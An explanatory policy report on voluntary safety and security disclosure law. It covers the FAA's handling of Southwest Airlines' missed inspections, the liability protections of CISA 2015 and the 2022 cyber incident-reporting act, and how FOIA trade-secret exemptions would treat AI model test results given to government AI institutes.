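Charalambe "Bobby" Boutris, an FAA inspector who worked under Gawadzinski, had been raising concerns about Southwest's handling of airworthiness directives since 2003. In February 2007 he told the airline he would check some of its aircraft records as part of an inspection due to begin on March 15, the day Southwest called Gawadzinski. Boutris believed the airline had searched its records because of his upcoming inspection. If he was right, the FAA should probably have rejected the disclosure for that reason too, since its rules already excluded reports made in anticipation of an inspection.

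On March 22, Boutris saw mechanics in Chicago repairing a crack in a Southwest plane and learned that the plane had been flying without the required inspection. He went to his office manager, Michael Mills, who asked the FAA's regional managers to investigate. Boutris also told the House committee about a second disclosure, made on March 20, that 70 planes had missed a check of the rudder's backup hydraulic system. He testified that Southwest again stated on the form that the violation had stopped and again kept flying the planes, this time for ten days.

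The FAA treated the people who complained worse than the supervisor they complained about. It removed Boutris from his duties for five months after an anonymous complaint that nobody substantiated, and transferred Mills to another office. It also transferred Gawadzinski, but never took him off oversight work completely. Douglas Peters, an inspector who led the office's first investigation, testified that the new manager looked at a picture of Peters's family and said he would hate to see Peters jeopardize his career and that of his wife, who also worked for the FAA.

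Another inspector, John Bassler, testified that the group's dislike of Gawadzinski seemed personal. Even if it was, Gawadzinski confirmed the main accusation himself. He told FAA investigators that he had been wrong to let the planes fly, and that he had thought grounding them would hurt the agency politically.

An FAA review had found by April 2007 that he condoned the flights. The FAA didn't open an enforcement case against Southwest until November, after Boutris and Peters had taken their evidence to the House committee and to the Office of Special Counsel, a federal agency that handles whistleblower complaints. According to Peters, the FAA gave the committee its investigation files only under threat of subpoena.

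### Was the program at fault?

The FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2006), which set the rules at the time, already required an airline to act immediately to end the violation. This condition was clear enough, but Gawadzinski granted Southwest the protection even though he knew the airline had not met it. If both had followed the rules, Southwest would have grounded its planes on March 15 and probably paid no penalty for the months of missed inspections.

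The program's design made this easier because a principal inspector could accept a disclosure and close the case without a manager's review, so Mills did not realize how serious the violation was. Gawadzinski also accepted a weak fix, in which Southwest would counsel its compliance staff on reading directives carefully and hire one more person. Southwest later reported that the fix had worked, but in February 2008 it disclosed missing the same inspection on three more planes. Scovel counted eight violations of four directives between December 2006 and March 2008.

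The FAA had plenty of warning. In 2005 Mills's concerns led to a review of whether Gawadzinski had accepted a disclosure of a violation that an FAA inspector had already found. The reviewers called one disclosure questionable but saw no wider problem. In 2006 an inspector who reported to Gawadzinski left the FAA and within two weeks became the manager in charge of Southwest's voluntary disclosures. The committee's chairman, James Oberstar, pointed out that because an airline has to report a violation before the FAA finds it, a friendly official can warn the airline that an inspection is coming and give it time to disclose.

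Scovel thought the FAA relied too heavily on disclosures and had come to regard airlines as its customers. But he supported the idea of the program and told the committee he had not found Southwest's problems nationwide.

### The penalty and the replies

The FAA withdrew the protection from Southwest and in March 2008 proposed a $10.2 million penalty, which CBS News' *Southwest Accused Of Inspection Failures* described as the largest ever. Even then, all but $200,000 was for flights after the airline knew about the missed inspections, according to Successful Meetings' *Southwest Airlines Charged with Flying Faulty Planes*. That is about $3 for each of the nearly 60,000 earlier flights and about $6,900 for each of the 1,451 later ones.

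Southwest settled in 2009 for $7.5 million. AviationPros' *FAA settles Southwest Airlines civil penalty for $7.5 million* reported that the sum would double if the airline failed to make specified safety improvements. NBC DFW's *Southwest Fined for Flying Without Inspections* reported that there were 13 of these improvements.

Southwest Airlines first responded that it had done what the program required. In a statement, its chief executive, Gary Kelly, said the airline had reported the gap voluntarily, worked out a solution with the FAA and fixed the problem, and that the penalty came as a surprise. At the hearing a few weeks later, Kelleher apologized. He said that an FAA official had allowed the flights but that this did not excuse them. He and Kelly still maintained that the planes had been safe, citing Boeing's opinion and the airline's many other inspections. Kelly also warned that a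 more punitive system would encourage people to hide problems.

Sabatini apologized on behalf of the FAA and blamed a failure to follow its procedures, made worse by feuding in the local office. He said no inspector had the authority to let an airline continue a violation. He asked Congress not to damage the disclosure programs over one case, and credited them with improving deicing, airport signs and maintenance procedures. Boutris disagreed that one supervisor was to blame, testifying that other inspectors and managers had been ignoring violations for years.

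### What changed afterwards

The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008) made eight recommendations, and the FAA agreed to six. The FAA had already begun requiring a manager's signature to accept a disclosure, and it still requires one both to accept and to close a case. The airline must now also involve a senior official, which makes it harder for a company's leaders to say, as Kelly did, that they learned of a disclosure almost a year later.

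Congress dealt with repeat violations in a 2012 law that requires the FAA, before accepting a disclosure, to confirm that neither the airline nor an inspector has previously found a violation with the same root causes. The law also created an office to investigate whistleblowers' complaints about aviation safety, and barred former inspectors for two years from dealing with the FAA on behalf of an airline they had recently overseen.

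The FAA had resisted an independent office in 2008 and offered an internal reporting system instead. Scovel's office called this response unacceptable because it added one more process to a system that did not work. Boutris had similarly asked the committee why managers would act on a call to a proposed hotline if they ignored the concerns he raised openly and on the record.

The agency also refused to rotate supervisors between airlines. It estimated that moving its principal inspectors every three years would cost $12 million a year, and objected to making their families relocate. Scovel's office suggested that the agency instead check regularly whether inspectors had become too close to the airlines they oversaw, and reassign those who had.

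## What does the US cybersecurity information-sharing law protect?

The aviation programs protect people and airlines that admit their own mistakes, while Congress wrote CISA 2015 mainly for companies that have information about an attack by someone else. Suppose criminals break into a bank's network and copy the account details of 200,000 customers. The bank's security staff trace the attack to 40 internet addresses. If the bank shared the list, other banks could block those addresses within minutes, and the government could check whether the same criminals were attacking anyone else.

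Before 2015, a bank's lawyers might well have told staff not to share information about cyber threats with anyone outside the bank. Federal wiretap and privacy laws let companies monitor traffic to protect their own networks, but were less clear about whether they could share what they saw to protect someone else's. If a company misjudged the law, the people whose communications it disclosed could sue. Companies also worried that exchanging security data with competitors would lead to antitrust claims, even after the Justice Department and the FTC tried to reassure them in April 2014.

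Companies also had reason to worry about regulators. In 2012 the FTC sued the hotel company Wyndham over security failures that let hackers steal hundreds of thousands of customers' card numbers. A federal appeals court ruled in August 2015 that the agency could bring such cases. A company that told the government how hackers got in could therefore be describing facts the FTC would need to prove in a case against it.

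Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (CISA 2015) in December 2015. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), the government had not known the extent of cybersecurity threats and had lacked the information to deal with them. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), credits the act with letting companies share information without fear of "costly, crippling litigation". The act does not require companies to share information.

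### What counts as a threat indicator

The act protects only two kinds of information, "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". An indicator is information that is necessary to describe or identify at least one of these things:

- malicious reconnaissance, such as strange traffic that seems meant to gather technical details about a network
- a security vulnerability, or a way to exploit one or defeat a security control
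- a way to trick a legitimate user into letting an attacker in
- malicious command and control, meaning the remote instructions that attackers send to a system they have broken into
- the actual or potential harm from an incident, including a description of the stolen information
- any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, unless another law prohibits disclosing it

A defensive measure is an action, device, technique or other measure that detects, prevents or mitigates a known or suspected threat or vulnerability. A firewall rule that blocks the 40 addresses on the bank's list is a defensive measure, while the list itself is an indicator. A program that broke into the criminals' server and wiped it would not qualify, because the definition excludes measures that substantially harm other people's systems without their consent.

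These definitions were originally in the act itself, but the U.S. Code now uses a general list of cybersecurity terms in 6 U.S.C. 650. The list covers attacks broadly but includes little about newer technology. According to the Congressional Research Service, the list does not explicitly cover the computers that run pipelines and power plants, and the act does not specifically address AI.

The word "necessary" in the law limits what information a company can share with legal protection. For example, a bank warning others about a flaw in a server has to describe the flaw, but it doesn't have to say which manager put off the repair.

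### Removing names and choosing a channel

Before a company shares an indicator, it must remove any information that it knows is about a specific person and not directly related to the threat. It can do this by reviewing the indicator or by using software set up for the purpose. If the bank's log shows the 40 addresses alongside the names of customers who were online, the bank must delete the names. It can leave in the email address the criminals used to send a fake invoice, even if they hijacked it from someone else, because the address is part of the attack.

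The bank may send the list directly to other banks. If it sends the list to the federal government electronically, the bar on lawsuits generally applies only if it uses a Department of Homeland Security system, which accepts emails, web forms and automated feeds. The U.S. Code has two exceptions. A company may talk to another agency about an indicator it has already shared, to describe the threat or develop a defense, and a regulated company may talk to its own federal regulator about a cybersecurity threat.

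The bank can therefore alert its banking regulator directly. It can also lawfully email the list to an FBI agent it knows, but if it has not already shared the list with the government, it may lose the bar on lawsuits. A bank could easily make this mistake while responding to an attack.

Homeland Security must automatically pass the indicators to the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Justice and the Treasury, and to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The heads of all these bodies must agree on any control that would delay or change what the others receive, so Homeland Security cannot decide alone to hold indicators back for review.

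A company that joins the Automated Indicator Sharing program signs an agreement and connects a server to its security equipment, so that its machines and the government's can exchange indicators automatically. The Congressional Research Service adds that companies can share in other ways, such as through an industry group that submits their information to the government.

### The protections

The law mainly protects companies from lawsuits over sharing information. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024), "no cause of action shall lie or be maintained in any court" against a private company for sharing or receiving a cyber threat indicator or defensive measure in accordance with the act. Courts must dismiss such cases promptly. The same section protects companies that monitor networks as the act allows. This safe harbor covers only conduct that follows the act, so a bank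 that knowingly left irrelevant customer names in the list it shared could lose it.

The act also protects companies that receive warnings. It creates no duty to act on an indicator, so a second bank that gets the list is not liable under the act for ignoring it. Its customers may still have a claim under another law.

Once the government has an indicator, agencies must withhold it from anyone who requests it under FOIA or under state and local records laws. The act requires them to do this "without discretion", whereas officials can often choose to release other exempt records. If the company labels the information as proprietary, the government must treat it that way. Sharing does not waive attorney–client privilege, trade-secret protection or any other legal protection that the information already had.

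The antitrust exemption covers companies that exchange indicators or defensive measures, or help one another deal with a threat, for cybersecurity purposes. Competing banks can share lists of hostile addresses, for example, but the exemption does not cover an agreement they make on the same call about what to charge customers for fraud protection. It also does not allow them to trade customer lists or plans for future competition.

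The government may use the information it receives only for purposes listed in the act. These include protecting computer systems, identifying threats and vulnerabilities, and dealing with specific threats of death, serious injury or serious economic harm. Officials may also use the information to protect children from serious threats and to prosecute some crimes, including identity theft, computer fraud, espionage and the theft of trade secrets.

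A separate clause bars federal, state, tribal and local governments from using the shared information to regulate a company's lawful activities. The clause specifically includes enforcement actions, and it also covers what a company does to comply with mandatory standards.

The main exception lets regulators with specific authority over cybersecurity use indicators to inform the rules they write and carry out for computer systems. If 30 banks report attacks through the same flaw, for example, a banking regulator could use those reports in deciding to require every bank to fix it. The clause also lets the government apply the procedures it creates under the act.

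The word "lawful" weakens this protection. If the bank broke a security rule by leaving its server unrepaired, that failure was not a lawful activity, so the clause does not clearly stop a regulator from using the shared information to punish the bank. The bank's lawyers could argue that punishing past failures is not a permitted purpose, but the regulator could reply that penalties serve a cybersecurity purpose by making banks repair their servers. A company that discloses such a failure cannot count on winning this argument.

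### A bank that shares too much

Suppose the bank sends Homeland Security the 40 addresses and also volunteers a three-page account of what went wrong. The criminals used a server flaw for which a repair had been available for four months, but a manager had postponed it twice to save money. An alarm went off on the night of the theft, but the employee on duty assumed it was false and went back to sleep.

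Under the definitions, the act probably treats the parts of this submission as follows.

| What the bank sends | Is it an indicator? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The 40 addresses | Yes | The act's protections apply |
| The flaw and how the criminals used it | Yes | The act's protections apply |
| A general description of the stolen data | Yes | The act's protections apply |
| The names of the affected customers | Generally no | The bank should remove them before sharing |
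| Why the manager postponed the repair | Probably not | The bank needs protection from some other law |
| Why the employee ignored the alarm | Probably not | The bank needs protection from some other law |

The bank could argue that the ignored alarm helps describe how the criminals defeated a security control. That argument is plausible for a technical detail, such as an alarm that gave too many false warnings to be useful, but much weaker for the manager's budget.

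If a customer then sues the bank for sharing the 40 addresses, the court should dismiss the case. But the act offers no defense if the customer sues because the bank's carelessness let criminals empty an account. That claim concerns the unrepaired server, and the bank would face it even if it had told nobody.

The act also leaves the customer free to prove the claim with the bank's own records. The customer cannot get the government's copy of the indicators through FOIA, but can ask the court to order the bank to hand over its repair logs and can question the manager under oath. The customer may even be able to use the bank's copy of the indicators, because the act has no general rule excluding them from evidence in private lawsuits.

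Unlike a pilot who reports to NASA, the bank gets no waiver of sanction, however quickly it reports. The act removes most of the legal risk of sharing the addresses but very little of the risk of admitting the failures. A sensible lawyer would tell the bank to send the addresses, the flaw and the firewall rule and leave out the rest. Other banks would then know what to block, but nobody outside the bank would learn that postponed repairs and unreliable alarms had made the theft possible.

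### The 2022 law on reporting incidents

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 takes a different approach by requiring companies to report and protecting the reports. It applies to companies in sectors such as banking, energy and health care, and leaves the details to a rule by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security. A covered company must report a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

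The Congressional Research Service describes the two laws as complementary. Under CISA 2015, companies and the government can continually exchange warnings to prevent attacks, while the 2022 act produces occasional one-way reports to the government about attacks that have already happened. The government had decided that voluntary sharing alone would not give it complete information.

A required report must include some information that a careful lawyer would leave out of a voluntary one, such as, where applicable, the vulnerabilities that the attackers exploited and the defenses the company had in place. In return, the 2022 act provides stronger protection for the report itself. Nobody may use the report as evidence in a court or before a regulator, or obtain it through discovery, the process in which each side in a lawsuit demands documents from the other. These protections also cover drafts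 and other documents that the company created solely to prepare the report. Companies that voluntarily report incidents outside the requirement get the same protections.

Like CISA 2015, the 2022 act has a FOIA exemption, preserves privilege and bars lawsuits over the submission of a report. It also prohibits governments from using information obtained solely through a company's report to regulate that company, and this protection is not limited to lawful activities. The prohibition does not apply if a regulator expressly lets companies meet its own reporting requirements by filing with the cybersecurity agency.

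If the bank described the postponed repair in a report under this act, the customer's lawyer could not show the report to a jury. The lawyer would have to prove the failures by questioning the manager and using the repair logs, which the bank did not create for the report.

A company that refuses to report loses much of this protection. The cybersecurity agency can first ask it for information and then issue a subpoena. If the company's answer to the subpoena suggests grounds for a regulatory penalty or a prosecution, the agency may pass that answer to the regulator or the Justice Department. This gives companies a reason to report before the government asks, much as the FAA's deadlines give pilots and airlines a reason to report early.

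No company has to report under the 2022 act until the agency's final rule takes effect. The agency proposed a rule in April 2024 that would cover more than 300,000 organizations. The act required a final rule by October 2025, but in September 2025 the agency moved its target to May 2026.

### The privacy objections

Civil-liberties groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, opposed CISA 2015 before it passed because they feared that companies would give the government large amounts of personal information without a warrant or the risk of a lawsuit. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, called it a surveillance bill. The act permits sharing "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so it overrides the privacy statutes that would otherwise let customers object.

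The duty to remove personal information addresses part of this concern, but critics thought it was too weak. A company has to delete only what it knows to be personal and unrelated to the threat, so it has little reason to look carefully. Supporters replied that a stricter duty would make companies check every indicator by hand, and the attack might be over before they finished. Both arguments are fair, and Congress mostly gave priority to sharing information quickly.

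Critics also objected to how the government can pass on and use the information companies share. Homeland Security can automatically send it to the Defense Department, which includes the National Security Agency, and prosecutors can use it in cases unrelated to hacking. For example, someone who threatens serious economic harm could face charges based partly on data that a company shared to stop a cyberattack.

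Supporters could point to the list of permitted uses, the privacy guidelines the act requires, and the penalties for officials who knowingly misuse the information. The definition of a cybersecurity threat also excludes actions protected by the First Amendment and actions that only breach a website's terms of service. These limits are real, but the exception for serious crimes is broad enough that the critics' concern had some basis.

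The evidence since then favors the supporters, with some caveats. According to the Congressional Research Service, recent reviews by inspectors general, the government's internal auditors, have not found that anyone shared personal information in violation of the act. But critics objected mainly to sharing that the act allows, which a search for violations would not reveal. The Service also notes that the automated program carries mostly indicators from government agencies, so the auditors may have had little private data to examine.

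### Two lapses and several short renewals

Congress set the act to expire after ten years, partly so that lawmakers would have to review it. The deadline came during a fight over government funding, and the act has since depended on a series of short extensions.

| Dates | Status of CISA 2015 |
|---|---|
| December 18, 2015, to September 30, 2025 | In force |
| October 1 to November 12, 2025 | Lapsed |
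| November 12, 2025, to January 30, 2026 | In force under a temporary funding law |
| January 31 to February 3, 2026 | Lapsed |
| February 3 to September 30, 2026 | In force under an annual funding law |
| October 1 to December 11, 2026 | In force under another temporary funding law |

Companies lost the act's protections for new sharing during the first lapse, as Mayer Brown's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025) explained. They kept those protections for anything they had shared earlier, because under the U.S. Code's *Effective period* the act still applies to actions they took before it expired.

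The November law extended the act to January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) reports that the act then lapsed again for several days and that the stop-and-start renewals make it hard for companies to plan.

President Trump signed the next extension on February 3. According to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*, it changed only the expiry date, from "September 30, 2025" to "September 30, 2026". The act now reads as though it had never lapsed, and Wiley Rein describes the renewal as retroactive to the original expiry. If that is right, a bank that shared its list in mid-October 2025 eventually got the protection, but it had to decide whether to share without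 knowing that Congress would renew the act retroactively.

On September 1, 2026, the House cleared a bill to extend government funding to December 11, and the president was expected to sign it (Roll Call, *Funding extension clears House, avoiding shutdown threat*, 2026). The bill would also move the information-sharing law's expiry to December 11 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

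### Why one senator has blocked a long renewal

A ten-year renewal has support from both parties, the Trump administration and most industries that use the act. In September 2025 the House Homeland Security Committee unanimously approved a bill to renew it through 2035. Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, has sponsored two bipartisan bills to do the same. One would leave the act unchanged, and the other would have protected companies retroactively for the 2025 lapse.

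Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the act, has stopped these efforts. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025), he wants any renewal to limit censorship by the cybersecurity agency, which he has said he would like to eliminate. He objects to the agency's attempts during the Biden administration to influence how social media companies handled posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election.

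In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Paul said he would support a long renewal if the Senate adopted his amendment. He said the amendment would make it illegal for the government to send the FBI to threaten social media companies. Peters called him "the impediment" and accused him of confusing the act with the agency that has the same initials.

Peters has the stronger argument about what the act does. It deals with data about attacks on computers and gives officials no power to tell a social media company which posts to remove. But even if the act isn't the source of the problem, Paul can use its renewal to demand a vote on something else, because businesses and the administration badly want the law. The Biden administration denied that the agency's work on disinformation had restricted free speech and said it had ended that work anyway. The Trump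 administration, which says it has cracked down on such work, still wants a renewal without conditions.

Supporters have tried to get around Paul by putting the renewal in the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. The House version for fiscal year 2027 includes a ten-year extension, but the Senate version does not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). On November 1, 35 business groups asked the negotiators to keep the extension. They argued that defenders have less time to warn one another because AI systems can now find and exploit weaknesses so quickly.

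Some supporters would settle for a shorter renewal. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share information about attacks, told Roll Call that he wanted a medium-term extension of the current text while Congress updates the definitions for AI. He thought the act's uncertain status might have discouraged organizations from starting to share.

On December 8, three days before the act was due to expire, House lawmakers introduced another temporary funding bill that would extend it (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). The bill would fund the government through March 19, 2027, but neither chamber had yet passed it. Democrats won the Senate in the November elections, so Paul will no longer chair the committee in the new Congress. Matishak expects the next chair to be Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, who co-sponsored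 Peters's bill to renew the act for ten years without changes.

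## How do trade-secret and public-records rules shield what a company hands over?

Even if Congress made CISA 2015 permanent, it would be little help to the AI developer in the opening example, because most of what a developer can tell an AI institute is neither a threat indicator nor a defensive measure. The developer would have to rely mainly on older, permanent laws about business secrets in government files.

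Suppose the company sends the American institute a 40-page file. Twelve pages explain how it trained the model, and the other 28 contain its test results, including the break-in and two safeguards that failed. The institute runs its own tests and writes a 15-page assessment. A journalist then files a FOIA request for all 55 pages.

### How the request proceeds

The Commerce Department's rule, in eCFR's *Confidential commercial information*, encourages companies to mark the parts of a file they think FOIA exempts, and the developer should do this when it sends the file. The marks lapse after ten years unless the company asks for longer and justifies it. They do not bind the institute, but a developer that made them in good faith normally has a right to written notice when someone requests the marked pages.

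The developer then has seven working days to object, or ten with an extension. It must identify the parts it wants withheld and explain why each qualifies. If it misses the deadline, the department assumes it has no objection. The objection can itself become public under FOIA, so a careful lawyer won't describe the failed safeguards in it.

If the institute decides to release some pages anyway, it must send the developer its reasons and wait another seven working days, or ten if it granted an extension. The developer can use that time to file a "reverse-FOIA" suit, which asks a federal court to block the release. The Supreme Court allowed such suits in Chrysler Corp. v. Brown (1979), but the developer has to show that the agency acted unlawfully or arbitrarily. Showing that an exemption applies isn't enough, because FOIA's exemptions generally allow agencies to withhold records but don't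 require them to.

If the institute withholds the pages instead, the journalist can appeal within the Commerce Department and then sue. The department has to tell the developer about the lawsuit. In court, the government must prove that an exemption applies, and the judge decides the question afresh.

FOIA gives agencies 20 working days to answer most requests, but answers can take much longer. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, the public filed a record 1.7 million requests in the last fiscal year, and the Education Department took an average of 171 days to complete a simple one, long enough that the developer may have replaced the model.

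Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a conservative Christian legal group, has already filed a public-records request with NIST for messages between the institute's staff and members of its consortium containing words such as "misinformation".

### What counts as confidential

The developer's objection would rest mainly on FOIA's Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and privileged or confidential commercial or financial information from outside the federal government. According to the Department of Justice's guide to the exemption, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, defines a trade secret narrowly in FOIA cases, as a valuable secret plan, formula, process or device used in making a product. The 12 pages on training probably qualify. The test results probably don't, because the same court ruled in 2001 that facts about how airbags perform are not trade secrets. The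 developer would have to argue that the results are confidential commercial information, and courts have changed the meaning of "confidential" twice.

The first test came from National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton (1974), in which a conservation group sought the financial records of companies that ran concessions in national parks. The D.C. Circuit held that information is confidential if releasing it would make it harder for the government to get necessary information in the future, or would substantially harm the competitive position of the company that supplied it.

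In Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1992), the same court adopted an easier test for information that companies volunteer. Nuclear utilities had set up an institute to study safety problems after the Three Mile Island accident. The institute gave the commission its reports on condition that the commission keep them private, and an advocacy group requested them. The court held that volunteered information is confidential if the company would not customarily release it to the public, so nobody had to prove competitive harm.

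The nuclear reports are a close precedent for the developer's file. The advocacy group objected that an agency and an industry could now keep information from the public by having companies volunteer what the agency had the power to demand. The court replied that FOIA doesn't require an agency to use its powers in the way that makes the most information public. The court is probably right about the statute, but agencies and companies could still use voluntary submission to avoid disclosure.

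The Supreme Court abandoned the competitive-harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (Gorsuch, 2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Agriculture Department how much each store received in food stamps. After the department gave up fighting the release, a grocers' trade group took over. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, consulted dictionaries from the time of FOIA's passage, which defined "confidential" as "private" or "secret" and did not mention competitive harm. The consumer group Public Citizen had urged the Court to keep the old test, calling it sensible and workable (Public Citizen, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader*).

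Under the new test, the company must actually and customarily keep the information private. The Court did not decide whether the government must also have given some assurance of privacy. The Agriculture Department had long promised stores privacy, so the grocers would have won either way.

Lower courts have since disagreed about whether the second condition, a government assurance of confidentiality, is required. The Department of Justice reports that trial judges in Washington treat a missing assurance as one factor among several, while some other judges have assumed that the government must have given one. Courts accept an implied assurance as well as an express one. But if the agency said beforehand that it would publish the information, the company generally loses its claim.

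The developer should therefore get a written promise before it sends the file, and then treat the contents as secret. Courts look at whether a company restricts internal access, marks documents and requires confidentiality agreements. If the developer has already described the break-in in its system card, the safety document that developers publish with a new model, it can't claim the same facts are private.

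### The foreseeable-harm rule

The FOIA Improvement Act of 2016 made it harder for agencies to withhold records. Even when an exemption applies, an agency may withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits release.

Courts disagree about what the 2016 rule adds to Exemption 4. Trial judges in Washington ask the agency to explain how release would cause harm, for example by damaging the company's business and so discouraging others from submitting similar information. The Second Circuit, in New York, looks for commercial or financial harm to the company. A federal court in California has held that release always does enough harm because it destroys the information's privacy, a reading that would leave the 2016 rule with almost no effect in these cases.

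The developer could probably meet any of these standards for its training methods, which competitors would want to see. It would have a harder time meeting them for the information about its failed safeguards. A trial judge in Washington ruled in 2013 that damage to a company's reputation does not make information commercial, and the D.C. Circuit held in 2023 that commercial consequences alone do not make it commercial either. The developer would do better to argue that it produced the results while developing a product and that rivals could learn from its methods. It might also fear that criminals would exploit the failures, but Exemption 4 protects commercial interests, so the government would need another exemption to withhold the pages for that reason.

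### Leaks and broken promises

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose a company's trade secrets, processes, operations or similar information without legal authority. Violators face a fine, up to a year in prison and the loss of their job. Prosecutors have seldom used the law, and the Supreme Court held in the Chrysler case that companies cannot sue under it directly.

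The act matters more in FOIA disputes. The D.C. Circuit has long held that it covers at least everything in Exemption 4, so an agency must withhold that information even if it would like to release it. The Department of Justice notes that the 2019 decision widened Exemption 4, and that the act may no longer cover everything in it. Agencies may now have a lawful choice between withholding and releasing some information.

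Companies also have a constitutional remedy if the government breaks a promise of confidentiality. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), Monsanto challenged a pesticide law that let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) disclose health and safety data that manufacturers had submitted. The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets can be property, so the government may have to pay for taking them.

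Whether disclosure took Monsanto's property depended on the law in force when the company submitted its data. Between October 1972 and September 1978, companies could designate data as trade secrets, and the law prohibited the EPA from disclosing them. Monsanto could reasonably rely on that protection, so disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. It had no such guarantee before 1972, and from 1978 the law specified which data the EPA could disclose. Monsanto could claim payment for a taking but could not use the claim to stop the disclosures.

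The Court added in a footnote that if disclosure reveals a pesticide's harmful side effects and sales fall, the lost profits are not a taking of a trade secret. A trade secret is valuable because it gives a company an advantage over competitors, and the company does not lose that advantage when customers stop buying a dangerous product.

An AI institute could therefore tell developers in advance that it will publish safety results but not training methods, and the developers would have little claim to compensation. But Monsanto needed the EPA's approval to sell its pesticides, whereas a developer that dislikes the institute's terms can withhold its information.

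### Research agreements and critical infrastructure

Two other laws give stronger protection. One applies to cooperative research and development agreements, in which a federal laboratory and an outside partner both contribute resources to a research project. Under the U.S. Code's *Cooperative research and development agreements*, the laboratory may not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtains from the partner, even if officials want to.

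The same section also lets the laboratory protect joint research results that would have been confidential had they come from the partner. The protection can include an exemption from FOIA and can last up to five years, which is longer than most AI models stay in use. An agency can extend the protection to 30 years for technology that may need that long to reach the market.

It is unclear whether this law covers the institute's agreements with developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that a spokesperson described the arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic as "updated MOUs", or memorandums of understanding. An MOU could still qualify, because the law covers almost any agreement in which both sides contribute staff, equipment or other resources to specified research. A developer that wants this protection should ask for an agreement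 that expressly invokes the statute.

The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 protects information about the security of systems such as power grids and water supplies if a company volunteers it to the Department of Homeland Security with a written statement that it expects protection. The government must then withhold it from FOIA requesters. If the company submitted it in good faith, neither agencies nor private plaintiffs may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent. An official who knowingly leaks it faces the same penalties as under the Trade Secrets Act. The law does not stop anyone from getting the same facts independently.

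These protections would suit a developer whose model can break into a power company's network, at least for the part of the developer's file about the power company. But the law covers submissions to Homeland Security, and the American institute is in the Commerce Department, so a developer that sends its file only to the institute probably gets none of them.

Patrick Leahy, then a Democratic senator from Vermont, called the 2002 law the most severe weakening of FOIA in its history. His complaint has some merit because a company could voluntarily give the government a document showing its own negligence and thereby keep that document out of court.

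Neither these laws nor Exemption 4 fully controls information sharing within the government. Exemption 4 governs releases to the public, so it does not stop the institute from giving the developer's file to the FTC. FOIA's exemptions also do not authorize withholding information from Congress. A court can still order the developer to give its own copy to a plaintiff, although the judge may restrict who sees it.

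### The British exemptions

Someone who wants the UK AI Security Institute's records can ask the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the institute is part of. Under section 41 of the Freedom of Information Act 2000, the department may withhold information it obtained from someone else if releasing it would be a breach of confidence that a court would recognize. Section 43 covers trade secrets and information whose release would be likely to harm someone's commercial interests, including the department's own.

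The British law gives more weight to the public interest than the American one does. Under section 43, the department must release information even if doing so would harm a developer's business, unless the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. Section 41 has no separate balancing test, but courts consider the public interest when they decide whether a breach of confidence is unlawful. The American Exemption 4 has no balancing test, so a product's danger does not by itself entitle the public to information about it.

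Requesters in Britain can also challenge a refusal more cheaply, by complaining to the Information Commissioner, an independent official who can order a department to release records. Either side can appeal to a tribunal. Developers have fewer formal rights there than in the United States. A government code of practice advises departments to consult a company before releasing its information, but the company has no veto.

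### Company data and government findings

Critics object that these laws hide dangers, and the government's conclusions about them, from the people exposed. Exemption 4 should not hide the government's conclusions, because it covers only information the agency obtained from outside. In Consumers Union v. Veterans Administration (1969), the government had tested hearing aids from several manufacturers and wanted to withhold the scores. The court held that the manufacturers had supplied the hearing aids but not the data, because government staff had tested them with government equipment.

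An institute's assessment of a model looks much like those hearing-aid scores, because the developer supplies the model and government staff test it. The journalist in the example therefore has a better claim to the 15-page assessment than to the 28 pages of company results, even if both describe the same break-in.

Company information is harder to separate from the government's own when the government's work draws on company data. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, the passengers' group FlyersRights asked the FAA for the documents behind its decision to let the plane fly again. According to the Department of Justice, a court allowed the FAA to withhold some of its own comments because readers could have worked out Boeing's information from them. The D.C. Circuit upheld the ruling in 2023. As a result, outside engineers could not fully check a safety decision that affected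 millions of passengers.

| What the institute holds | Does Exemption 4 probably cover it? |
|---|---|
| The developer's training methods | Yes, as trade secrets |
| The developer's unpublished test results | Yes, if it keeps them private and release would do foreseeable harm |
| Results the developer has published | No |
| The institute's scores from its own tests | No, unless they would reveal the developer's information |
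| The institute's summary of the developer's results | Yes, to the same extent as the results |

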